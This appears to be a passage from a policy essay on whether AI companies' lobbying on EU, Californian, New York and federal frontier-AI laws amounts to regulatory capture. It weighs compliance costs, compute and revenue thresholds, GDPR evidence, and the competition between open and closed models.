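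The paper predates both ChatGPT and Altman's testimony, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI told Washington and Brussels different things at the same time. But in May 2023, about a week after the hearing, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a threat he withdrew within days. In both capitals, he wanted licences for models that did not exist yet and light rules for the ones OpenAI was selling.

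Other companies wanted exemptions. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed described industry efforts to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and raise its compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. A company trying to burden small rivals would instead want a low threshold.

Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs with a reputation as a critic of the technology industry, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral, a French start-up founded in 2023. Wei and colleagues call him a co-founder of the company, while Birhane and colleagues describe him as a shareholder and adviser. The lobbying fits the entry-blocking theory, which predicts that newcomers will fight strict rules. But the theory also predicts that established companies will defend those rules, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not.

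In 2023, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry, according to a figure cited by Wei and colleagues. Birhane and colleagues cite documents obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, as evidence that companies got safety obligations reduced and won exemptions for important products. They also argue that officials weakened the code of practice for general-purpose models, which industry helped draft, until its human rights protections were optional.

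OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the finished code in 2025, but Meta refused. If the code mainly protected rich companies from poor ones, we would expect Meta to have signed it and Mistral not to have.

### California and New York

California's SB 1047 is the best single test of the regulatory capture critique, because it would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI could afford to comply, and few start-ups could afford to train a model the bill would cover. If OpenAI had wanted a regulatory barrier around the frontier, it could have supported the bill.

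On 21 August 2024, OpenAI sent Senator Scott Wiener a letter opposing his California AI safety bill (OpenAI, 2024). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that regulation should be left to the federal government, and that the bill could slow progress and drive talent out of California. He wrote that OpenAI was joining "other AI labs" in opposition, as quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress*. Google and Meta had also objected to the bill, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI companies, campaigned hard against it.

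Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). The warning about departures from California was also weak, because the bill would have covered anyone doing business there, wherever they were based. The preference for federal law is more defensible, since a developer releases the same model in every state. But no federal frontier bill was close to passing, so in practice the choice was between California's rules and none.

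Business associations argued similarly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Governor Newsom that regulation had an important role but that SB 1047 was premature and would duplicate federal efforts. Five months later Trump revoked the executive order that contained the main federal duties for frontier developers. The companies' own letters are an incomplete record of lobbying, because a company can stay silent, or even sound friendly, while an association it pays for opposes the bill. Wei and colleagues found that trade groups generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and that many companies were much less supportive of it in private than in public.

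Anthropic, the lab friendliest to SB 1047, first asked Wiener to narrow the bill, particularly the state's power to act against poor safety practices before any harm had occurred. He accepted many of its suggestions, which weakened the bill. The company then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

Elon Musk supported the bill outright. His company xAI was barely a year old and far behind OpenAI, the kind of competitor that critics said strict rules would keep out. Musk also had other reasons to support the bill, since he had warned about AI for years and was in a bitter dispute with OpenAI. Still, OpenAI, the market leader, opposed the strict bill while a challenger backed it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if market leaders were using regulation to block new competitors.

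A defender of the capture theory can answer that companies favor strict rules only when the rules burden their rivals more, and that SB 1047 exposed the leading labs to large penalties and possible orders to stop. That is a fair answer, but it makes the theory harder to test, because support for a bill then counts as capture and opposition means only that the bill was too burdensome. Defenders of the theory need an example of a rule that the leading labs supported because it burdened them little and their rivals heavily.

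OpenAI's response to SB 53 in 2025 comes closer to regulatory capture. It asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if the developer had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had done both, so it would have had little more to do, while a competitor that had done neither would have had to meet California's rules separately. The advantage would have been small, since anyone can sign the EU code, and the request would have reduced what California could demand of OpenAI. It looks more like an attempt to avoid a second set of rules than to keep competitors out.

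Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, though it said it would have preferred a federal standard. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs warned that the law could squeeze out start-ups and entrench the largest companies. That warning is hard to reconcile with the law's text, which puts most duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million.

Jack Clark of Anthropic worried in June 2025 that New York's RAISE Act was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the weaker version that Governor Hochul signed in December and asked Congress to follow with a national law.

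### Washington

Altman asked for licences in May 2023. On 8 May 2025, he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, said Europe required approval in advance and asked how harmful it would be for the United States to do the same. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He still wanted some regulation, provided it didn't slow American companies down, and said complying with fifty different sets of state rules would be very difficult.

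If Altman proposed licensing in 2023 to exclude competitors, he had more reason to want it in 2025. By then xAI was building very large data centres, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight model that alarmed American investors. Yet Altman argued against licensing. He may never have meant the original request, or he may have adjusted to a president who disliked regulation. Both explanations are unflattering, but neither supports the claim that OpenAI was trying to get a licensing law passed.

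Other companies had supported licensing less consistently than critics sometimes implied. Microsoft called for licences for highly capable models in May 2023, but Google told the Commerce Department the following month that it preferred to divide AI regulation among existing agencies. Meta, which was releasing open-weight models, had the most to lose from a licensing requirement and never supported one.

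By March 2025 OpenAI and Google were asking the White House for pre-emption, a federal override of state AI laws. That spring Congress considered a ten-year freeze on such laws, with no federal frontier rules to replace them. According to the Financial Times, lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to adopt the freeze. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Had it passed and been against the public interest, it would have been a nearly pure case of weakening capture, because a freeze without federal rules lightens the burden on large and small developers alike.

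Amodei publicly opposed the freeze. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he argued ten years was too long for a technology moving so fast and could leave nobody overseeing it. He asked for a national transparency standard and noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already publishing safety policies, although no federal law required them to. A standard based on those policies would have required little new from the three companies.

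Lobbying can also be studied through formal comments to federal agencies, which anyone can read. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract and classify the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The pattern in these comments is the opposite of the one described by a theory of capture in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match.

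Tran and colleagues conclude that little supports the idea that public comments *alone* let companies control what regulators know. A company that can get a private meeting doesn't have to rely on the evidence it cites in public comments. Citation counts also don't measure influence. They cite earlier research in which businesses and other well-resourced commenters had disproportionate influence on final rules, so an agency may give a short letter from Google more weight than a long one from a university.

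### Election money

In December 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would donate to candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Only four interviewees considered donations and gifts an important channel of influence at the time, although another expected them to become one.

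In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched a super PAC called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supported a single national framework instead of state laws, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own super PACs to support friendly candidates in state elections. Birhane and colleagues describe a single super PAC formed by Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, which appears to merge the two efforts.

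Campaign spending is better evidence than testimony because it is expensive, and it came from both sides of the supposed conflict. Andreessen Horowitz has long argued that frontier rules would protect companies like OpenAI from start-ups. If that was right, Brockman, OpenAI's president, was paying to remove his own company's protection. He gave the money personally, and OpenAI could have wanted something different, but it would be odd for a company to pursue rules that block new competitors while its president financed a campaign against the politicians who wrote them.

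Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation is much smaller than Leading the Future's starting funds, but it backs stricter rules, and spending that much is some evidence that Anthropic's support for them is sincere.

### What experts and news reports add

The best-known research on what AI companies want from American policy predates most of these fights. Wei and colleagues held 17 interview sessions of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank staff and funders. Four of the sessions were with experts from Europe or Britain. None of the interviewees worked at the time for a company that developed general-purpose models.

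Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, duties that fell on a model's users instead of its developer, and self-regulation. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. A think tank expert thought developers were not trying to build regulatory barriers because they had yet to turn their products into successful businesses. An economist thought such barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars, since that cost already excludes almost everyone.

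The think-tank expert's reason is weaker now. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 Anthropic had reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company with profits to protect has more reason to want a barrier to entry than one still looking for customers. The economist's point holds up better, though it applies only to rules that cover no one below the frontier.

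Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, but many worried about how much influence the industry already had. The researchers showed them a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 sessions, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10, and companies' control of information in nine. Media capture and the social or intellectual status of company executives each came up in seven.

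Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Companies told officials that regulation would help China win an arms race, offered their voluntary safety policies as a model for law, or steered meetings towards engineering details. A former congressional staffer compared such meetings to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which it knows far better than anyone else in the room. Such influence can weaken a law before anyone drafts it, and it would not appear in a record of letters about bills.

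Advocacy included private meetings, panels and dinners. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, with industry employing 85% of them. One interviewee described a trade association's $25 million campaign advertising the benefits of AI. As examples of academic capture, interviewees described companies funding laboratories, providing computing power, and promoting scholars who already agreed with them, which can tilt a debate without changing anyone's opinion.

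The sample was small and not random, and Wei and colleagues found some participants through people they knew. Showing participants a list of channels may have led them to mention some they wouldn't have thought of themselves. The study looked for harmful influence by companies and left out cases where their involvement might have improved a law. Its main limitation here is that the experts were predicting what companies would want from rules before any US frontier bill had tested this. Their prediction of pressure for weak rules held up well over the next eighteen months.

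Birhane and colleagues also found more resistance to regulation than demand for it. They listed 27 mechanisms companies use to capture regulation, then found 249 instances of them in their 100 news articles. The most common mechanisms included ignoring existing laws and interpreting them in contentious ways, mostly in disputes over competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

The 249 instances don't measure how much capture occurs, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure it. Their results also depended heavily on which articles they read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search. The gap reflects how the articles were chosen. Researchers interested in capture had collected articles about it, while Reuters was reporting the news around AI summits, and private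 lobbying rarely makes the news.

The study's definition of capture is also broader than Wei and colleagues'. A company that trains on copyrighted books without permission may be breaking the law, but it hasn't influenced a policymaker, so Wei and colleagues would not call this capture. The study is more useful as a catalogue of methods than as an estimate of their effect. The most common justification it found was that regulation stifles innovation, which is still informative because a company seeking strict rules would need a different argument.

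### Anthropic and the charge of entry-blocking capture

The evidence for entry-blocking capture is stronger if a company wants rules that copy what it already does. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want to write its existing practices into law, so that it spends nothing more on compliance while its competitors have to catch up. Other interviewees were more charitable. The same law could also satisfy a company that sincerely puts public health and safety first, as one interviewee thought some do.

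Anthropic's proposals fit the staffer's description better than OpenAI's. In June 2026 the company published a framework for federal law that went beyond the rules in California and New York. According to The Decoder, developers would have to publish safety frameworks, issue risk reports at least every six months, and report serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

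Amodei went further on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the labs, limits on AI improving itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. Under the plan, as *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summarises it, a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. The government could block training or releases. Anthropic had already begun to work with embedded evaluators, so it would have a head start on at least one of the duties it wanted to impose.

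David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that the duties are fixed costs, which large labs can absorb, especially if they sell a single family of models, but which are too high for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. Fortune (2026) reported that he had made a similar accusation in August, when he repeated on a podcast that Anthropic was using fear of AI to win favourable rules. He did so after the investor Gavin Baker relayed a second-hand claim that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company.

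Amodei replied to Baker that it was "a false choice" to say that regulation concentrates AI in a few hands and that AI spreads widely without it. He said that equating regulation with capture was an oversimplification common in Silicon Valley, and pointed out that many people elsewhere see regulation as a limit on corporate power. This is a good reply to the claim that all regulation is capture, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's proposal is free of it.

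The details of the plan are more persuasive. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei opposed a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas, and said that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company using regulation for its own benefit would normally ask for both protections. Anthropic's June framework had accepted some pre-emption, but only if it was "surgical", the word used in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and if the federal rules were at least as strict. It also proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, which would make it harder for any lab, including Anthropic, to choose a lenient one. The government had already cut off public access to two of Anthropic's models that summer, so Amodei knew that a power to block releases could be used against his own company.

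These details are evidence against weakening capture. They are less useful for judging entry-blocking capture, because a start-up would also have to deal with fifty states and the threat of lawsuits, with less money for lawyers.

Whether the proposed delay would help Anthropic depends on the delay's design. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Suppose it finishes a model in January and a rival finishes an equally good one in April. If each must wait 90 days before using its model for research, Anthropic can start in April and the rival in July, so Anthropic keeps its three-month lead. But if the law held every lab at a fixed level of capability until that lab had proved its safeguards, the rival could catch up while Anthropic waited. Altman and Brockman proposed something closer to this on the same day as Amodei's essay, arguing for shared limits on how far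 AI may surpass humans, with labs having to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

A company's request for regulation does not prove good faith. VandeHei and Allen treat these appeals as extraordinary because businesses have usually fought limits on competition, and suggest that "maybe we should believe them", but Yandle's London weavers were asking for protective rules eight centuries ago. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by six weeks is better evidence of good faith, because the company gave something up and restricted nobody else. But the delay was temporary, and a company with a lead can accept a short delay more easily than one trying to catch up.

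Sacks also has a financial interest, since venture capitalists profit when the start-ups they own grow without new costs, just as Anthropic may profit from rules it can easily meet. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks proposed in September to rely on product liability instead of an approval regime. Amodei wants both liability and regulation because he thinks neither is enough alone. Both men's motives are a reason to check their claims, but they don't show whether the claims are true.

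Other critics accept strict rules but object to the companies helping write them. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, and thinks an unregulated race would be the worst outcome, but he doesn't want the industry to police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, similarly rejects Trump's view that no regulation is needed and warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Congress could satisfy these critics by adopting much of Amodei's plan, as long as the companies didn't draft the legislation.

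Sacks's argument about costs depends mostly on where a law sets its threshold. In October he criticised a draft bill circulating in Congress, which he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft treated any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a frontier system. After Amodei's November essay, Sacks said this threshold was about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times higher than the draft's.

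A rough calculation suggests that he has a point. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run at the proposed threshold costs about $14 million, and one a hundred times larger costs about $1.4 billion. Spending $5 million on compliance would add 36% to the cost of the smaller run and less than 0.4% to the cost of the larger one. The 36% increase would be a serious burden for a company that can raise little more than $14 million. It would also conflict with Amodei's stated aim, reported by Lawfare, of sparing smaller companies that are not working at the frontier.

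His example of small custom models is less convincing. A business usually makes one by adapting a model that somebody else has trained, which takes far less computation than the threshold. The law would cover the adapted model only if it also counted the original developer's computation, and legislators could write the law to exclude that computation.

Safety advocates reply that smaller models can also be dangerous, particularly if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. That may justify a low threshold, but it doesn't make compliance cheaper. Congress could reduce the cost by subsidising small developers or, as California largely did, by exempting companies below a certain revenue, though an exemption would leave some capable models outside the rules. Sacks said in October that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies".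 On that point, he and Amodei disagree more about which other companies the law should cover than about whether to regulate the leading labs.

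## Whether frontier rules keep new competitors out

Sacks and Amodei disagree about which companies a frontier law should cover. Coverage matters for competition because compliance costs are largely fixed, so they take up a larger share of a smaller company's budget.

This table uses invented figures to illustrate the effect. Compliance costs $1 million a year, and developers that spend less than $100 million a year are exempt.

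| Developer | Yearly spending | Compliance share, no exemption | Compliance share, with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $10 million | 10% | 0% |
| Growing | $100 million | 1% | 1% |
| Large | $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Without an exemption, the small developer spends a tenth of its budget on compliance, a hundred times the large developer's share. An exemption removes that cost and gives the small developer a tiny advantage. But a company that grows past the exemption threshold takes on the whole cost at once. At 1% of the company's spending, the cost would hardly deter anyone. If compliance cost $20 million instead, it would take 20% of the growing company's budget, and the company might prefer to stay below the threshold.

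### Published estimates of the cost

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, the strictest version then under negotiation. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months, and would fail its first outside evaluation and pay for a second. Its figures add up to about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>. The investment needed to build the model rises much faster, from €61 million to €2 billion, so compliance costs fall from 1.34% of that investment to 0.07%.

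The Future Society called these costs negligible and used them to argue for stricter rules. Its percentages are low partly because it compared the costs with a total that included the full price of buying the chips and, for every developer, a €41 million wage bill based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. A start-up that rented its chips and spent a quarter as much on wages might build the smallest model for about €12 million, and compliance would then add about 7%. That would be a real handicap, though the EU law as passed puts its heaviest duties only on models at least ten times larger.

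American estimates are lower still, but they cover lighter duties. The Commerce Department estimated that its proposed rule on quarterly reports, published in the Federal Register (2024), would impose a total burden of 5,000 hours a year on "between zero and 15 companies". Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute divided the total by 15 to get 333 hours per company. Three trade groups told the department that its total was far too low. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, also cites a government audit of such paperwork estimates, which found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

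Rinehart tried to get a better estimate by asking chatbots to play a compliance officer. For the Commerce rule, Claude estimated 1,140 hours in the first year, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280, so two of the three estimates were close to the government's. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart 2025) used a similar method on the RAISE Act before its amendment and got 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 a year after that. Chatbot estimates of how long this work takes are doubtful. Still, Rinehart opposed the bill, and even his highest figure comes to only $562,000 at an assumed $200 an hour, about 0.6% of the $100 million a developer had to spend on training before the bill covered its model.

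These estimates cover staff time and, in the European case, evaluators' fees, but not the cost of waiting, which could easily be larger under a licensing regime. If the small developer in the table waited six months for approval, it would spend $5 million before it could sell anything, five times its yearly compliance cost.

### How a threshold comes to catch smaller developers

A compute threshold spares small developers only while large training runs are expensive. At $2 an hour for a rented chip, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs about $140 million. If, for example, the price of computation halved every two years, the same run would cost $35 million after four years and less than $9 million after eight. The same threshold would then cover companies that the law's drafters had meant to exempt.

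The number of models above the existing thresholds is rising quickly. In December 2023 The Future Society listed two models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold the EU later adopted. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number at about 30 by April 2025, with two above the US threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the EU threshold (90% confidence interval 103 to 306) and 81 above the US threshold (45 to 148).

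The forecast counts models, not companies, and a few large developers could release most of them. It also doesn't separate growth caused by higher spending at the leading labs from growth caused by falling prices. Higher spending would put more of those labs' models over the threshold without affecting any small company, and only falling prices would bring in developers with modest budgets.

California and New York deal with this by adding a revenue test. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York requires every developer of a model above the compute threshold to publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. The additional duties apply only to developers with revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year. The law does not cover companies that only use other developers'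 models or build applications on them. The start-up with $35 million to spend would therefore have to publish a report in New York but would have few other duties under the law.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), both state laws count the computation used in later fine-tuning and modifications as well as in the original training. A developer that keeps improving the same model could therefore cross the computation threshold sooner, even if no single training run exceeds it.

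A revenue test protects start-ups but is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but has no product yet has no revenue, however capable its models are. Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to match the measure to their aim, using headcount or revenue to spare start-ups and results on tests of dangerous capabilities to prevent misuse. But a developer learns its test results only after training, while it can estimate computation beforehand and prepare to comply. The two states' combination of computation and revenue is a reasonable compromise, since computation determines which models are covered and revenue determines how much their developers must do.

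The EU has no such revenue test for its heaviest duties, so it depends more on revising the threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that the Commission may update the figure, and the US Commerce Department promised to update its own. Dickinson's work on technology law gives a reason to doubt such promises. He argues that rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies often avoid it, leaving outdated rules in force. Large companies are also the best placed to ask for a revision, but they gain nothing if an agency exempts their smaller rivals.

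Safety may require lowering the threshold, as the white paper suggested, because improving algorithms let developers build capable models with less computation. A legislature that relies on computation alone has to choose between leaving some capable models unregulated and covering more small companies.

Frontier rules currently cover few companies. The European Commission wrote in 2024 that "a handful of companies" developed the models with systemic risk, and Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* also describes the companies covered by New York's law as a handful. The Commerce Department's upper figure of 15 included owners of very large computing clusters as well as developers, and the department described all of them as well-resourced technology companies. Illinois's outside audits are probably the most expensive new duty in any of the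 state laws, and according to KPMG they also apply only to large companies.

### Evidence from data protection law

No frontier law has been in force long enough for economists to measure its effect on competition. The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used for purposes such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers,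 which regulators watched most closely.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found a larger effect. They studied 4.1 million apps on Google Play between 2016 and 2019, and estimated that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Much of the evidence comes from comparing the store before and after the law, so other changes around the same time could explain part of the fall.

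These studies make the critics' worry hard to dismiss, because a law with no licensing requirement and a popular aim seems to have driven out many small companies. But the GDPR applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, including an app made by one person, which makes it the case in the table without an exemption. Frontier laws cover a handful of developers, most of them rich. An app costs so little to build that a modest legal bill can make it unprofitable, while the same bill would be a tiny share of a frontier model's budget. The GDPR is a better guide to what might happen under a law on hiring software, which would bind thousands of ordinary firms.

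The websites that dropped small suppliers were choosing whom to trust with a legal risk, and large suppliers looked safer. A bank buying an AI model might still reason similarly and insist on a developer with a recognised outside audit, even if a revenue test exempted smaller developers from having one. Over time, exempt start-ups might have to pay for audits to win customers.

### The market since 2023

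Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, counts only four substantive providers of closed models at the top of the market, and describes the open-weight field as far more crowded. Licensing did not cause that concentration. The Future Society's list from December 2023 tentatively included the start-up Inflection as the only company besides OpenAI with a model above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Three months later Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and Inflection stopped competing at the frontier before any frontier law could have burdened it.

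Chip costs explain what keeps new competitors out much better than the rules do. The Future Society estimates that a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need €1.36 billion of chips and €0.58 billion of other hardware. Together these make up 97% of the investment and cost more than a thousand times as much as complying with the strictest draft of the EU's rules. Renting the hardware would cost much less, but compliance would still come to only about 1% of the cost of the $140 million run described above. Removing every duty in the current laws would therefore do little to help a company that can't afford the chips.

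Open-weight models have nevertheless stayed close behind closed ones. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed models. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026 on its own capabilities index.

Other measures are less favorable to open models. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models lagged by four to six months on the nine benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on the eight with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private benchmarks probably better reflect the gap a customer would notice.

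Researchers disagree even about how the gap has changed. That study found it smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. The blogger yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a different index and found almost the opposite, with the gap peaking at nearly ten months in December 2024 and falling to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. Being only a few months behind also doesn't make a company a commercial rival. Interconnects notes that many people still pay for the best closed model, and that use of open models is concentrated on a few of them.

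The period of light rules gives some support to both sides. Several developers came within months of the frontier, which would have been unlikely if the existing rules were a serious barrier. But very few companies can afford to lead, and some of them, such as Google, were already very large.

### Why this does not clear licensing

None of this shows that licensing would have been harmless, because neither the United States nor the EU had a licensing regime. California's law took effect only in January 2026, and the EU could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. xAI and DeepSeek had reached or approached the frontier before either date. Gans feared that investors would refuse to fund start-ups if they expected licensing, and a count of developers would not include start-ups lost in this way.

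Developers in China have produced many of the strongest open-weight models under compulsory security assessments, which is evidence that an approval system doesn't always stop new companies from competing. It is weak evidence about the American proposals, though, because the Chinese assessments mostly concern content and ordinary security. A test for dangerous capabilities might be slower, and an open-weight developer might have no way to pass it.

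The damage from a licence would depend largely on whether newcomers waited longer for approval than established companies. Suppose a newcomer finishes a model three months after a leading lab finishes an equally good one. If the agency takes six months to review each model, the newcomer still reaches the market three months behind. If it takes two months to review the leading lab's model, because it knows the company, and six to review the newcomer's, the gap grows to seven months. An estimate of compliance hours would not include this added delay, and drug regulation suggests that such differences in review time can arise unintentionally.

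A licensing law could limit the protection customers get from foreign competition. The United States can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model, but the law could stop American companies from hosting it. Customers would then lose some of the open-weight alternatives that have kept the market competitive.

### Who would bear the costs

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that public support for safety rules makes it easy to overlook who might profit from them. He defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly, and thinks AI safety has "enormous potential" for it. Rules that shut out smaller developers would harm those developers, and would also harm the public by weakening competition.

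The second group could lose far more than the first. Suppose, again with invented figures, that customers spend $50 billion a year on AI models and that a captured licensing regime lets the remaining companies raise prices by 5%. Customers would pay $2.5 billion more each year, while ten licensed companies spending $1.4 million each on compliance would spend $14 million in total. If Metcalf is right, most of the loss would therefore come from higher prices rather than paperwork, and subsidizing compliance costs would offset very little of it.

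Metcalf makes a case for caution, but the potential for capture is not evidence that it has happened. Under his definition, a rule that burdens start-ups by accident wouldn't count as capture, since nobody used power to obtain it. The existing state laws also fit his account poorly, because they put most of their duties on the richest companies. His warning applies better to a future licensing agency, or to a law with a low compute threshold and no revenue test.

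*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) describes the opposite order, in which market concentration gives large companies more power to lobby, and capture then weakens the policies meant to restrain them, including competition policy. On this view, chip costs could lead to captured rules even if today's rules did not cause the concentration. The paper treats this as a reason to regulate early, before the companies grow stronger, whereas Metcalf's argument is a reason to be careful about how the first rules are written.

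Metcalf also reviews several proposals for preventing capture and finds them insufficient or not detailed enough. That is a fair criticism of safeguards that depend on how officials behave, such as the white paper's waiting periods and in-house expertise, which wouldn't stop an agency from favouring applicants it knows. A statutory exemption depends less on officials' conduct. Companies can lobby over the $500 million figure too, but legislators would have to change it in a public vote, while an agency can let one applicant's review drag on without announcing it.
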